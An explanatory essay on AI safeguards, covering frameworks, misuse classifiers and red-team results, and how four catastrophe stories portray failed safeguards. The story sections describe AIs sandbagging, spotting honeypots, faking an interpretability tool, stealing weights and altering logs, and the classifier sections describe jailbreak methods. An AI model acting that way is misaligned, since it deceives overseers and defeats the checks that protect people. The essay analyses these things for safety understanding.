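# Have AI safeguards been removed or neglected? What risk stories assume and what developers deploy

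## What counts as a safeguard, and what it means to remove one

An AI safeguard is a measure meant to stop an AI system from causing harm, or to limit the harm it causes. The systems that matter most here are large language models, which learn patterns from vast amounts of text and can then answer questions and write software. With tools such as a browser or a command line, they can also work as agents, which carry out a task over many steps with little supervision. A handful of companies build the most capable models, including OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini) and xAI (Grok).

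Stories of AI catastrophe usually begin with a missing safeguard, and critics often accuse AI companies of removing safeguards. To check either claim, a reader needs to know which safeguard it refers to and what happened to that safeguard.

### Where safeguards sit

Some safeguards are part of the model. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers use part of training to teach it to decline harmful requests (refusal training) and to act as they intend.

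Other safeguards are outside the model, so the developer can change them without retraining it. They include checks on who may open an account, programs that monitor for abuse, and classifiers, which are usually smaller models that label a request or an answer as allowed or harmful. An agent may also run in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep it away from outside systems.

The developer's own computers need protection too, because a thief who copies the weights can run the model with no classifier around it and can train the refusals away. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared twelve companies' rules in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It points out that safeguards on a released model work only while the weights stay securely with the developer. The same computers hold unfinished models, and OpenAI's *Securing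 our frontier model training environment* (October 2026) explains that these may not yet have gone through all their safety training. OpenAI therefore relies more on sandboxes and monitoring during training, and more on the model's own alignment and the controls around it as more people gain access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

The remaining safeguards are company rules. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal committee of company leaders recommends which safeguards a model needs, top management accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. Such rules don't block requests themselves, so they work only if they lead someone to build safeguards that do, or to hold the model back until those safeguards exist.

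Developers typically combine several measures rather than rely on one, as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, describes. This approach is usually called defence in depth. If a filter and a second check each miss one dangerous request in ten, and they fail independently, one in a hundred gets through both. If the same trick fools both, one in ten still gets through.

### Misuse and misalignment

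Misuse is when a person uses an AI system to do harm, for example by asking it how to make a nerve agent. Misalignment is when a system pursues aims that its developer did not intend, which can cause harm that nobody wants. An AI agent told to make a program pass its tests, for instance, might delete the tests or break into another machine to find the answers.

California's Senate Bill 53, which regulates the largest AI developers, defines a catastrophic risk as one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. The definition includes harm from a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also includes harm from a model that, with no meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or an act that would be a serious crime if a human did it.

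A measure against one of these dangers may do nothing against the other. A classifier that looks for requests about weapons will not catch an agent that starts causing trouble at the twentieth step of an ordinary programming job. A sandbox without internet access does not stop a person from reading a weapon recipe off the screen and taking it to a laboratory. A model that faithfully does what its user wants will also do what a criminal wants, unless something makes it refuse. Some measures help against both dangers, such as strong security around a model's weights, which makes it harder for a thief to steal them and for the model to copy itself out.

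Google DeepMind's policy treats misuse and misalignment separately. According to METR's excerpts, DeepMind assesses misuse risk by considering how much a model would add to an attacker's abilities. For misalignment, it has a more tentative scheme with two levels, based on how well a model understands its own situation and can evade oversight. At the lower level, DeepMind cannot rule out that the model would seriously undermine human control if the company took no further measures. A model reaches the higher level when monitoring its outputs, including its working notes, is no longer enough to rule this out.

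The evidence for misuse safeguards also differs from the evidence for misalignment safeguards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that whether someone can misuse a system depends on the safeguards and how developers test them, while loss of control depends on careful training, how well developers can see inside a model, and their willingness to hold it back. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, so he is describing his own company's task. Testers can attack a misuse filter and count how often it fails, but the evidence on misalignment is less direct. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that undetected severe misalignment is very unlikely, and that its other measures would probably limit much of the damage. It lists as a limitation that models might recognise tests more often than it believes,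 which would weaken the evidence from those tests.

### Safety frameworks and capability thresholds

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The first appeared in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write one, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve published frameworks. All twelve provided for safeguards on released models and eleven provided for securing the model weights, but only eight set conditions for halting development.

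Generally, the developer first describes a plausible route from a model's abilities to severe harm, such as a novice using it to make a biological weapon. From this it derives a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a model would make that route possible. It then tests its models, trying to draw out their full ability, since a weaker test would make them look safer than they are. If the results reach the threshold, the developer must put stronger safeguards in place before it continues. In OpenAI's version, a model reaches the "High" level in biology when it gives meaningful help to someone with basic technical training in creating a known threat, and the company may not release it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" level, where a model could, for instance, enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, safeguards must be in place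 during development, whether or not the company plans a release.

The mechanism operates in practice. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI reported preliminary evidence that its upcoming model Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, and described stronger monitoring and security for its research.

Whether a model has crossed a threshold also depends on judgement, because thresholds are written in words and test results are numbers. Anthropic has a threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace at which AI improves. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the company stated in a filing to investors that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had seen in current ones. A document dated one day earlier had put its newest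 released model below the threshold, with the caveat that the assessment was uncertain. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the outside reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning line. If a threshold triggers a safeguard, whoever decides that a model has crossed it also decides when the safeguard is due.

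Frameworks began as voluntary promises, and part of their content has since become law. Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. OpenAI now has a Preparedness Framework for its own approach and a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* for legal requirements, and the two may define catastrophic risk differently.

### Two ways to argue that a model is safe

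Anthropic's 2025 *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model that was far enough below the capability thresholds, or one that was past a threshold if the company had put the required safeguards in place. The first condition corresponds to the inability argument, that the model cannot do the dangerous thing, and the second to the safeguards argument, that it can, or might, but other measures keep the ability from causing harm.

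Researchers who study safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use, make finer distinctions. *Safety Cases* (2024), by Clymer and colleagues, describes four kinds of argument. Inability means that the model is not capable of harm, and the other three apply to models that are. Control means that outside measures would prevent a catastrophe, trustworthiness means that the model behaves well even though it could cause harm, and deference means that credible AI advisers vouch for it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that developers would start with inability arguments, which are relatively easy to make, and would have to abandon them once their models crossed dangerous thresholds.

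For biology, this happened between May and August 2025. The researcher Zach Stein-Perlman traced the change through four companies in AI Lab Watch's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*. Anthropic made it in May with Claude Opus 4, OpenAI in July with ChatGPT Agent, and Google DeepMind in August with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. xAI released Grok 4 in July but announced only in August that the model needed such safeguards. Each company now said that its strongest model might substantially help extremists, though not states, create biological weapons. Each also claimed to have measures that blocked such help and kept extremists from obtaining the model's weights.

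"Might" matters in that claim, because the companies had not shown that anyone could build a weapon this way, only stopped ruling it out. Stein-Perlman thought their earlier denials were weak. Frontier models already outscored almost all expert virologists on questions from the experts' own specialities, and he thought the companies' reports on the previous generation had failed to show that those models lacked dangerous abilities. If he is right, models may have had these abilities some time before the announcements. In the same year, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* introduced a separate kind of report on whether safeguards work, alongside the company's reports on what a model can do.

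The change made a failed safeguard more serious. A model that cannot help design a pathogen still cannot when somebody switches off its classifier, but if the model can help, and the classifier is the reason for calling it safe, switching the classifier off removes that reason. A developer can also test a finished model's abilities before release and repeat the test when new tools or further training might raise them, whereas a safeguard has to work every day the model is in use and on every route by which people reach it.

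A developer may rely on both arguments for the same model. In the 2025 policy that METR excerpted, xAI set limits on how often its models could answer restricted questions in biology and chemistry. For cyberattacks, it still argued that basic refusals were enough because its models remained less capable than a human professional. The 2025 change also concerned misuse. Stein-Perlman considered misalignment and theft of the model weights the larger problems, and thought the companies were much less prepared for them. He was judging from published documents, and he said some of his estimates of the companies' security were guesses.

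By late 2026 developers were applying the safeguards argument to training as well as release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that structured safety documentation should come before any further frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method in which a model learns from rewards. In November OpenAI proposed that all developers should show sufficient safeguards before they build more powerful systems, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen its safety and security measures, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

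### Four meanings of "removed"

Suppose a pharmacy chain runs a chatbot on its website, with a filter that stops it from recommending more than a medicine's maximum dose. The chain has also said publicly that a pharmacist reviews every update. Four different things could happen to these safeguards, and a newspaper might use the word "removed" for any of them.

The chain may withdraw its written promise that a pharmacist reviews updates, while the pharmacist goes on reviewing them. Customers are no worse off that day, but they can no longer hold the chain to the review.

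A developer may switch off or loosen a safeguard that works. For example, an engineer might make a filter less sensitive after customers complain that it blocks harmless questions about vitamins, while the developer's public statement stays unchanged.

Suppose the chain puts the same chatbot on a telephone line, but the filter checks only what people type on the website. Callers never had this protection, so nobody has removed it.

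Someone can also defeat a safeguard that is still in place. For example, a customer asks for a scene in a play in which a nurse explains how to exceed the dose, and the filter lets the answer through. This can happen even when the chain is running everything it promised to run. An input that defeats a safeguard this way is called a jailbreak.

None of the four proves carelessness. Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed versions with reduced safeguards for trusted users, provided that vetting, monitoring and other controls gave equivalent assurance. A company can even lower a safeguard without breaking its commitments. AI Lab Watch documented that the 2025 frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all allowed weaker measures if other developers went ahead without comparable ones. OpenAI set conditions, including a public acknowledgement and a level of protection still higher than the rival's.

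The four also differ in how easily outsiders can detect them. Anyone can find a withdrawn promise by comparing two versions of a public document, but will learn little from this about what the company runs. An outsider can demonstrate a jailbreak by performing one. A loosened filter, or a use that the filter never covered, is much harder to see without access to the company's systems or an account from someone who has it. In 2025, for example, Stein-Perlman found that some companies' measures against misuse seemed adequate if enabled, but he could not tell whether the companies kept them on all the time.

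## What stories of AI catastrophe assume about safeguards

Four especially well-known stories of AI catastrophe all contain safeguards, and most of those safeguards are in place when they fail, although critics often object that such stories need careless engineers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom told one in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and the AI researcher Paul Christiano told another in *What failure looks like* (2019). The other two, both from 2025, are the scenario *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, and the story of an AI called Sable in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

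### Four stories and their safeguards

In Bostrom's story, AI has spent years driving cars and flying military drones, and people have noticed that smarter systems have fewer accidents. A research group then builds a more general AI that can improve itself. The group tests it carefully in a sandbox, gets the best possible results, and lets it out. Bostrom calls what follows the treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves cooperatively while it is weak and strikes once it is strong enough.

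The sandbox works until people open it, which they do because the tests misled them. The AI need not have planned this from the start. Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make the project's sponsor happy. At first the best way to do that is to give good answers and earn money, so the AI behaves well without pretending. Later it becomes clever enough to see that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. An AI might also break down in some interesting and reassuring way, so that engineers who study the failure trust the next system more. More tests of the same kind would not help, because each pass would only make the researchers more confident.

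Christiano describes a catastrophe with no moment when AI escapes. In the first half of his story, AI makes companies and governments much better at pursuing whatever they can measure. For example, a police force that wants fewer complaints and a public that feels safe eventually achieves both by suppressing complaints and hiding its failures. People notice such problems and correct the measures until doing so becomes too complicated for human reasoning.

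The second half concerns AI systems that seek influence. Training rewards good performance, which also helps a system gain influence, so training may not weed out these systems. Christiano calls the measures against them "immune systems". They work only while the people or systems doing the checking understand more than the system being checked. Careless tests can make things worse, because if people give more influence to systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best way to gain influence.

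The end may come when a war or a cyberattack sets off many automated failures at once, or quietly, when military leaders give an order and nothing happens. Some governments try to stop, but they fall behind economically and militarily. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano compared the situation to handing work to 100 billion employees. People eventually cannot undo the change because almost everyone doing anything in the world, by then mostly AI systems, does not want them to.

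*AI 2027* has the most safeguards of the four. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, in a race with a Chinese rival, and most of the trouble starts in internal deployment, when OpenBrain uses its models for AI research. The company successfully trains its models to refuse dangerous requests. When outside evaluators retrain a public model, Agent-3-mini, on data about biological weapons, it gives amateurs detailed instructions. But on OpenBrain's servers, it resists jailbreaks so well that terrorists get little out of it. A later model, Agent-5, reaches the public only after a safety case shows that it would always refuse malicious requests, which is true according to a footnote. Two years later, a successor of Agent-5 uses its own biological weapons to kill almost everyone.

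Security around the weights fails earlier, in February 2027, when China steals the weights of Agent-2 even though OpenBrain has been strengthening its defences. The attackers use an insider's administrator access to copy the weights in fragments from about 25 servers in under two hours. One of OpenBrain's monitoring systems detects the transfer and alerts the company's leaders, but this does not stop the theft.

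The decisive failure involves Agent-4, a model that is better at AI research than any human and treats most of OpenBrain's rules as an annoyance. OpenBrain monitors it with an older model, probes that search its internal activity for signs of bad intent, and honeypots, which are tests that tempt a model to misbehave when nobody seems to be watching. Agent-4 recognises the honeypots because they are shorter and simpler than its real work, but OpenBrain catches it in other ways. Some copies get better at certain safety tasks when noise disrupts their workings, as if Agent-4 had been using part of its ability to do those tasks badly. The probes also keep picking up thoughts of deception and takeover. But each sign could have an innocent explanation, and the probes sometimes raise false alarms.

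In the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's safety team wants to stop using Agent-4. With the Chinese rival two months behind, a committee of company leaders and government officials votes 6–4 to keep using it. OpenBrain applies some quick fixes and the warning signs go away. Agent-4 then builds Agent-5 to serve its own goals, and Agent-5 designs much of the system that monitors it. Agent-5 also produces a fake tool for reading a model's thoughts, which gives accurate results in every test but falsely reports that Agent-5's own thoughts are harmless. The government and OpenBrain had agreed on an emergency shutdown system for data centres, and in late 2027 people could probably still shut Agent-5 down, but it makes sure they never see a reason to.

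In the other ending, the safeguards are the same until the committee votes, this time 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain then locks the memory shared by all copies of Agent-4, so the copies have to write to one another in English, and weaker models search the messages for lies. The company also brings in several dozen outside researchers, and it eventually finds that Agent-4 is misaligned and shuts it down.

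Yudkowsky and Soares give their fictional company, Galvanic, precautions too. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which compares the book with a video version, quotes a passage in which Galvanic "was diligent in training AIs to avoid escaping". The company uses half a dozen techniques, all of which had worked on earlier models. One night it runs its AI, Sable, on 200,000 processors for sixteen hours to solve mathematical problems. Sable reasons in strings of numbers instead of English, and its way of thinking changes so much during the run that an alarm built around its old thoughts does not go off. Sable avoids proving the Riemann hypothesis because that would attract attention.

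Sable has no direct internet access, so it uses the next round of training to strengthen certain thoughts by repeating them while it solves problems. The engineers like the results in the morning, train on them, and release Sable to corporate customers days later. According to SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Sable then steals its own weights from Galvanic, replaces those of the company's next model, and alters the logs. After Sable causes a pandemic, people depend on that next model for treatment.

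| Measure | Bostrom | Christiano | *AI 2027*, race ending | Sable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse filters | No role | No role | Hold to the end | Minor role: a model warns a researcher against making a virus, and he goes ahead |
| Monitoring | No role apart from the tests | Works until AI systems outthink it | Catches Agent-4; Agent-5 later subverts it | Fails when Sable's way of thinking changes |
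| Containment | Holds until the researchers open the sandbox | None: AI spreads through the economy | Agent-4 has no need to escape | No direct internet access, until Galvanic sells access to Sable |
| Security of the weights | No role | No role | China steals Agent-2 | Sable steals its own weights |
| Honest test results | Good results mislead the researchers | AI systems game the tests | Mixed at first, later faked | Sable hides what it can do |
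| Power to stop | Lost after release | States that stop fall behind; later, orders have no effect | The committee votes against using it | Nobody sees a reason in time |

Test results mislead people in all four stories, and better misuse filters would hardly change any of the endings. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that strong AI systems run across many computers, so no single switch can shut them down. OpenAI is now working on fully autonomous shutdown procedures, after AI agents escaped their controls and broke into another company's systems. In *AI 2027* and the Sable story, people are still able to stop long after they have lost the will or the reason to do so.

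### The careless-engineer objection

In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that catastrophe stories assume people gifted enough to build an all-powerful AI and foolish enough to give it control of the universe "without testing how it works". Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, made a similar point in a public debate with other researchers in 2019. He wrote that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to build a super-intelligent machine with open-ended objectives that contained no safeguards. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base their argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) less on clever engineers than on the institutions around them.

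Together they give an argument with four premises:

1. Anyone who can build a dangerously capable AI is a very good engineer.
2. Good engineers test a powerful machine and limit what it can do before they rely on it.
3. They can build the limits into the machine's goals.
4. If a developer slips, regulation and slow adoption keep the AI out of high-stakes work until people understand it.

If all four are true, a catastrophe would need an implausible amount of carelessness from a great many people.

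Narayanan and Kapoor have evidence for the last premise. They compiled about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave, such as whether someone will commit a crime. Most of these still run on simple, decades-old statistical methods, and safety is a major reason. Regulators also learn from failures. They introduced new curbs on trading after the 2010 Flash Crash, in which automated trading probably played a part.

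The same essay gives reasons to doubt that good engineers test properly. A tool that Epic sold to hospitals for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, missed two thirds of cases. It had looked accurate in internal testing because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Microsoft's developers apparently did not expect people to hold long conversations with the early Bing chatbot, which behaved erratically when they did. Google seems never to have tested Gemini's image generator on historical figures. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the chatbot and the image generator were not very consequential. Their confidence comes from the restraints on high-stakes uses and does not depend on engineers being especially thorough.

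Pinker's version does not fit the four stories well, because people in all of them run tests. Bostrom's researchers test their AI at every stage, and Galvanic had checked its techniques on earlier models. Their tests fall short because an unsafe AI can pass them by acting safe.

LeCun's premise has a different problem. OpenBrain writes down the goals and limits it wants and trains its models on them, but its researchers cannot set a model's goals directly or check whether the training worked. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point about real AI in *Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?*, on their book's website, where they say that modern techniques do not produce AIs that pursue the ends their inventors want. LeCun could accept this about today's language models, which he regards as a dead end, and still expect engineers to control a different kind of AI with limits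 built into its design. The disagreement would then be about what engineers know how to build rather than how careful they are.

Answering the critics with an AI that outwits its safeguards has a weakness. An author can always make the AI clever enough to beat whatever a critic proposes, and the story then shows only what the author assumed. *AI 2027* openly assumes that its later models reason in a form people cannot read. It acknowledges that if models kept reasoning in mostly faithful English, misalignment would be much easier to notice and its story would be more optimistic. AI in Context retold the Sable story with an AI that reasons in text, as current models do, so the plot does not depend on the AI's thoughts being unreadable. The retelling does not show, however, that a real monitor would miss what Sable was doing.

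The other common reply is that competition makes careful people skip steps. OpenBrain's committee understands the safety team's case but carries on because stopping might give China the lead. In *Why is Galvanic depicted as being fairly careful?*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that they gave Galvanic precautions so that readers could not dismiss the AI's success as a product of cynicism about companies. They expect the most reckless real companies to be much worse, and think those are the ones that matter, because if three responsible companies hold back and a fourth rushes ahead, the fourth builds the superintelligence.

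*Can developers just keep the AI in a box?* describes how, fifteen years ago, sceptics insisted nobody would be dumb enough to give an advanced AI much freedom of action. They were wrong, since companies now connect their models to the internet and let them run code, because a model that can do things is worth more money. But the companies believed those models were too weak to be dangerous, so their decision differs from knowingly connecting a dangerous AI like Sable. Companies also do not always put speed first. Anthropic delayed training by at least six weeks, although six weeks is less than the two-month lead that OpenBrain's committee was afraid of losing.

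Yudkowsky and Soares concede part of the objection, calling Galvanic's carelessness "one of the weakest points in the story". They write that Galvanic could have connected fewer processors or waited years for a better science of alignment, and that a company that backed off at the first few warnings could avoid killing everyone. But they think one company's caution would only delay a catastrophe if others keep building smarter systems that nobody can align. They and the critics agree that the story requires somebody to ignore a danger. The critics doubt that capable engineers would do this, while Yudkowsky and Soares think companies already do.

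The objection is strongest against the Sable story, where the engineers review one night's results, train on them and release a product within days. In *AI 2027* it applies to the committee's vote but hardly to the safety team, which does most of what a critic could ask. Bostrom's researchers have no warning to ignore, and they are careful given the evidence they have, though one could fault them for relying on good behaviour in a sandbox and then removing the sandbox.

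Pinker's and LeCun's arguments do not apply to Christiano's story, because no engineer in it makes a decisive mistake. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does apply, because the story requires police forces, governments and armies to hand work to AI faster than they learn to check it, and they expect adoption to stay slow in such high-stakes uses. Their argument helps less against the middle of *AI 2027*. They see risks as arising mainly from deployment rather than development, and so treat the speed of research as a side issue. But Agent-4 gains its hold over OpenBrain while doing research inside the company, before slow adoption by hospitals or ministries could make a difference.

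### Why a failed safeguard in a story is no evidence

A story about an accident has to include a safeguard that fails, because otherwise the accident wouldn't happen. The writer will make the safeguard fail whether it would really fail once in ten years or once in ten thousand, so readers can't use the story to tell which rate is right.

Detail makes a story more convincing but less probable. If a plot needs five independent steps and each has an even chance, the whole plot has about a 3 per cent chance. Christiano acknowledges this about his own story: "Any precise vision for catastrophe will necessarily be highly unlikely." But this does not show that catastrophe is unlikely, since it may come about in many other ways. Finding the flaws in Sable's plan shows that this plan would fail, but is little evidence about the others.

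Yudkowsky and Soares accept that too. According to SuperSummary, they use the coda to their story to call its details illustrative and present only the ending as a prediction. They compare humanity to someone playing chess against Stockfish, who cannot foresee the program's moves but can foresee losing. People know that Stockfish wins because it has repeatedly beaten strong players. Nobody has such a record for a superintelligence, so the comparison assumes what is in dispute. The essay *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticizes the book for offering vague theoretical arguments, parables and a whole part of fiction where readers would expect evidence. This is a fair criticism of the Sable story, but the arguments in the rest of the book need a separate answer.

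*AI 2027* is a partial exception. It was written one period at a time without a particular ending in mind, then scrapped and rewritten the same way, and it drew on about 25 tabletop exercises. If that account is accurate, the catastrophe followed from the writers' assumptions, which makes the story better evidence of what they expect, though not of how often real safeguards fail. The hopeful ending was planned, and a note to *AI 2027* says it was harder to write because it had to reach a good outcome from a difficult situation. That outcome required safeguards that held, so their success there is no more informative than their failure would be in a story planned to end in disaster.

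Stories can still suggest what to look for, such as whether real models recognise honeypots. But estimating how often barriers fail requires records that also include days when nothing went wrong.

### Bhopal and commercial aviation

On the night of 2 December 1984, water got into a tank of methyl isocyanate, a very poisonous chemical, at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. The reaction sent about 40 tonnes of gas over the city. Thousands of people died, and the exact number is still disputed.

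The plant had several safety systems for such a leak. A refrigeration unit could cool the tank, but managers had shut it down months earlier. A flare tower could burn off escaping gas, but a section of its pipe was missing. A scrubber that could neutralise gas was on standby, and the water sprays could not reach high enough. Union Carbide blamed a saboteur for the water in the tank, while others blamed poor maintenance. In either case, several of the systems were out of action before the leak began.

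Bhopal counts against the premise that people who can build a dangerous plant will also look after it. Good engineers had designed those safety systems, and a company losing money on the plant let them lapse. It also shows that several layers of safeguards provide little protection when one cause, here neglect, disables them together. But Bhopal is also a selected case. People know about the missing pipe because of the disaster, and nobody has counted the plants that ran with similar faults and had no leak.

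The comparison between AI and the chemical plant is reasonable for a filter that somebody switches off to save money, but it fits misalignment less well. Chemists knew how to cool and neutralise methyl isocyanate, so the plant mainly needed repairs and attention, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody yet knows how to give an AI the goals its makers intend. An AI might also behave differently when it is being watched, unlike a tank of chemicals. However, AI companies can often restore a software safeguard much faster than a plant can replace a corroded pipe.

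Unlike stories of catastrophe, commercial aviation's records include the flights that land safely. *Airline safety* (2024), by Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra, puts the worldwide risk of death at one in 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–1977 and one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Much of the improvement followed accidents. After an airliner flew into a Virginia mountain in 1974, American regulators required equipment that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground. Congress required airliners to carry collision-avoidance systems after two aircraft collided over Cerritos, California, in 1986. LeCun has compared AI with aviation, arguing that engineers could only make jet travel safe by refining it over many years.

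Competition has weakened barriers even in aviation. Boeing developed the 737 MAX to compete with a new Airbus, and added software that could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Regulators around the world then grounded the aircraft until Boeing had changed the software. Aviation's strong safety culture did not prevent either crash, but it did mean that regulators had the power to ground the aircraft and were willing to use it.

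Aviation could learn from crashes because people were still able to investigate after each one, which they could not do after the catastrophes in these stories. They could try to learn from smaller failures instead, but Christiano argues that if people deal well with small failures, they may get no medium-sized warnings before a large one. A long record of improvement can also mislead people if, as in Bostrom's story, an AI behaves well only while it is weak. Aircraft do not perform better because they are being tested, and the same type stays in service for decades, while AI companies replace their models within months.

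Misuse resembles aviation more closely. People try to get around the filters on commercial AI systems all the time, and most attempts do little damage. A company that records these attempts can find and fix the weak points, as long as the first successful attempt is not itself a catastrophe.

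## How safeguards against misuse work in deployed products

A user with a little laboratory training who asks an AI chatbot how to grow a dangerous virus may face six safeguards on a well-protected service. The company checks the user's account, a classifier examines the question, the model's training inclines it to refuse, another classifier examines the answer as the model writes it, staff or software later review the account, and the company can suspend it. Companies combine these safeguards differently and keep some details secret so that attackers cannot study them.

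### From the question to the suspended account

The account check uses what the company knows about the customer, which may be only an email address and a payment card, or may include proof that he works at a laboratory. A customer who passes can use the service, sometimes with tighter or looser limits. The check misses anyone who has no record of misuse or who uses somebody else's account. What the company learns about a user can also affect the model's answers later. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its model GPT-6 Astra, the company trained the model so that it can apply stricter limits to users flagged as potentially high risk. The model may not answer such a user's question if it has both harmless and harmful uses, even though it would answer an ordinary user.

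When a user types a question, the first classifier scores how likely it is to be harmful, usually taking the earlier conversation into account. If the score is above a threshold the company chose, the service blocks the request. A plain request for instructions to make a virus is easy to catch. The classifier is more likely to miss a request that the user has disguised or split into harmless-looking pieces, or one that seems innocent until someone reads the answer.

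If the question gets through, it reaches a model that has had refusal training. In this training, developers give the model many harmful and harmless requests and reward it for declining the harmful ones and helping with the rest. The model then responds based on the whole conversation, with a full answer, a refusal, or an answer that leaves out the dangerous part. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of whether responses to harmful requests stay within the company's policies and whether the model refuses legitimate requests.

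Refusal training changes tendencies across the whole model, so there is no separate rule that an engineer could look up and correct, and unusual wording can get around those tendencies. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) reports that 86 per cent of jailbreaks in one test succeeded against a Claude model that relied on refusal training alone. The researchers had kept only attacks that worked on a model with no refusal training, so the figure describes determined attackers rather than ordinary users. Newer models do better. OpenAI found Astra much harder to jailbreak than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, even without the classifiers that protect the public product. Part of the gap comes from the test, because OpenAI's attack programs had written one set of prompts specifically to defeat its earlier models. But Astra also did better against attack programs that OpenAI had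 not used in training it.

As the model writes, an output classifier repeatedly scores the answer so far for dangerous material. When the score passes a threshold, the service stops the answer, even mid-sentence. This catches some requests that looked innocent but led to dangerous answers. It misses answers that disguise their dangerous content, and it cannot take back what the user has already read. The software around a classifier can also fail. In one of Anthropic's tests, a programming error let users receive up to 128 more tokens (the word fragments a model writes in) after the classifier had flagged an answer.

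Reviewers later examine an account's flagged exchanges together and decide whether to do nothing, tighten the account's limits or suspend it. They can find a pattern that no single message shows. OpenAI's safety context system combines warning signs from several conversations, and OpenAI has tested it on conversations about self-harm and violence. But a review usually happens after the model has answered, and it may miss someone who spreads questions over several accounts.

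Suspension stops further questions from one account. The man keeps whatever he has copied, and he may open another account or go to another company.

### How a list of rules becomes a classifier

Anthropic has published an unusually detailed account of its classifiers. Sharma and colleagues start from a written list of rules, which they call a constitution, that describes what the classifier should block and what it should allow. For chemical weapons, the allowed subjects include common medications and high-school chemistry, and the forbidden ones include acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals. Without the rules on what to allow, the classifier would refuse too many harmless questions about the same subject.

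Anthropic then uses language models to turn the list into training data:

1. A model that Anthropic has trained to be helpful, but not to refuse, writes questions for every category on the list.
2. The same kind of model writes harmful and harmless answers to them, and another model removes any accidental refusals.
3. Software multiplies the examples by translating them, rewording them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks.
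4. A further model invents new attacks from descriptions of old ones.
5. Engineers add a large pool of harmless conversations, which they collect from contractors rather than from Claude's users.

This produces many labeled examples, which Anthropic uses to train two classifiers. If a new danger appears, the company can edit the list and generate new examples without waiting to collect them from real criminals.

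The input classifier is a language model that labels the user's message as harmful or harmless. Anthropic also trains it to block users' attempts to agree on a code with the chatbot, since an answer in code could get past the output classifier.

After each token *t* of an unfinished answer, the output classifier gives a probability *p*(*t*) that the complete answer will be harmful. During training, each complete answer has a label *y*, which is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it is not, and the training procedure penalises the classifier at every token for the difference between *p*(*t*) and *y*. As training continues, Anthropic gradually replaces *p*(*t*) in this penalty with the highest probability so far, because in real use a single probability above the threshold ends the answer. Using the highest probability from the start could make training unstable, since only one token in each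 answer would then affect the weights.

Anthropic first built a prototype and invited 405 people to attack it. It estimates that 183 of them actively took part. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all dangerous questions in a field. Someone trying to build a weapon would need such a method because they have many steps to complete and may not be able to tell right answers from wrong ones. Participants tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours (range about 3,200 to 7,400), and none of them found a universal jailbreak. But the prototype also refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, so Anthropic could not have sold it.

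The company then built a cheaper version from a smaller model, with rules that covered only chemical weapons. In automated tests, which included kinds of attack that were not in the training data, the classifiers cut the share of successful jailbreaks from 86 per cent to under 5 per cent. They increased the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations and added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model.

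The prototype withstood thousands of hours of human attack but was unusable. These good figures come from the usable version, which Anthropic tested only with programs. When the researchers applied the improved method to the prototype's wider list of weapons, the false alarm rate was about 1.74 per cent, so covering biology as well as chemistry probably led to more refusals than the 0.38 figure indicates.

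### A cheaper successor

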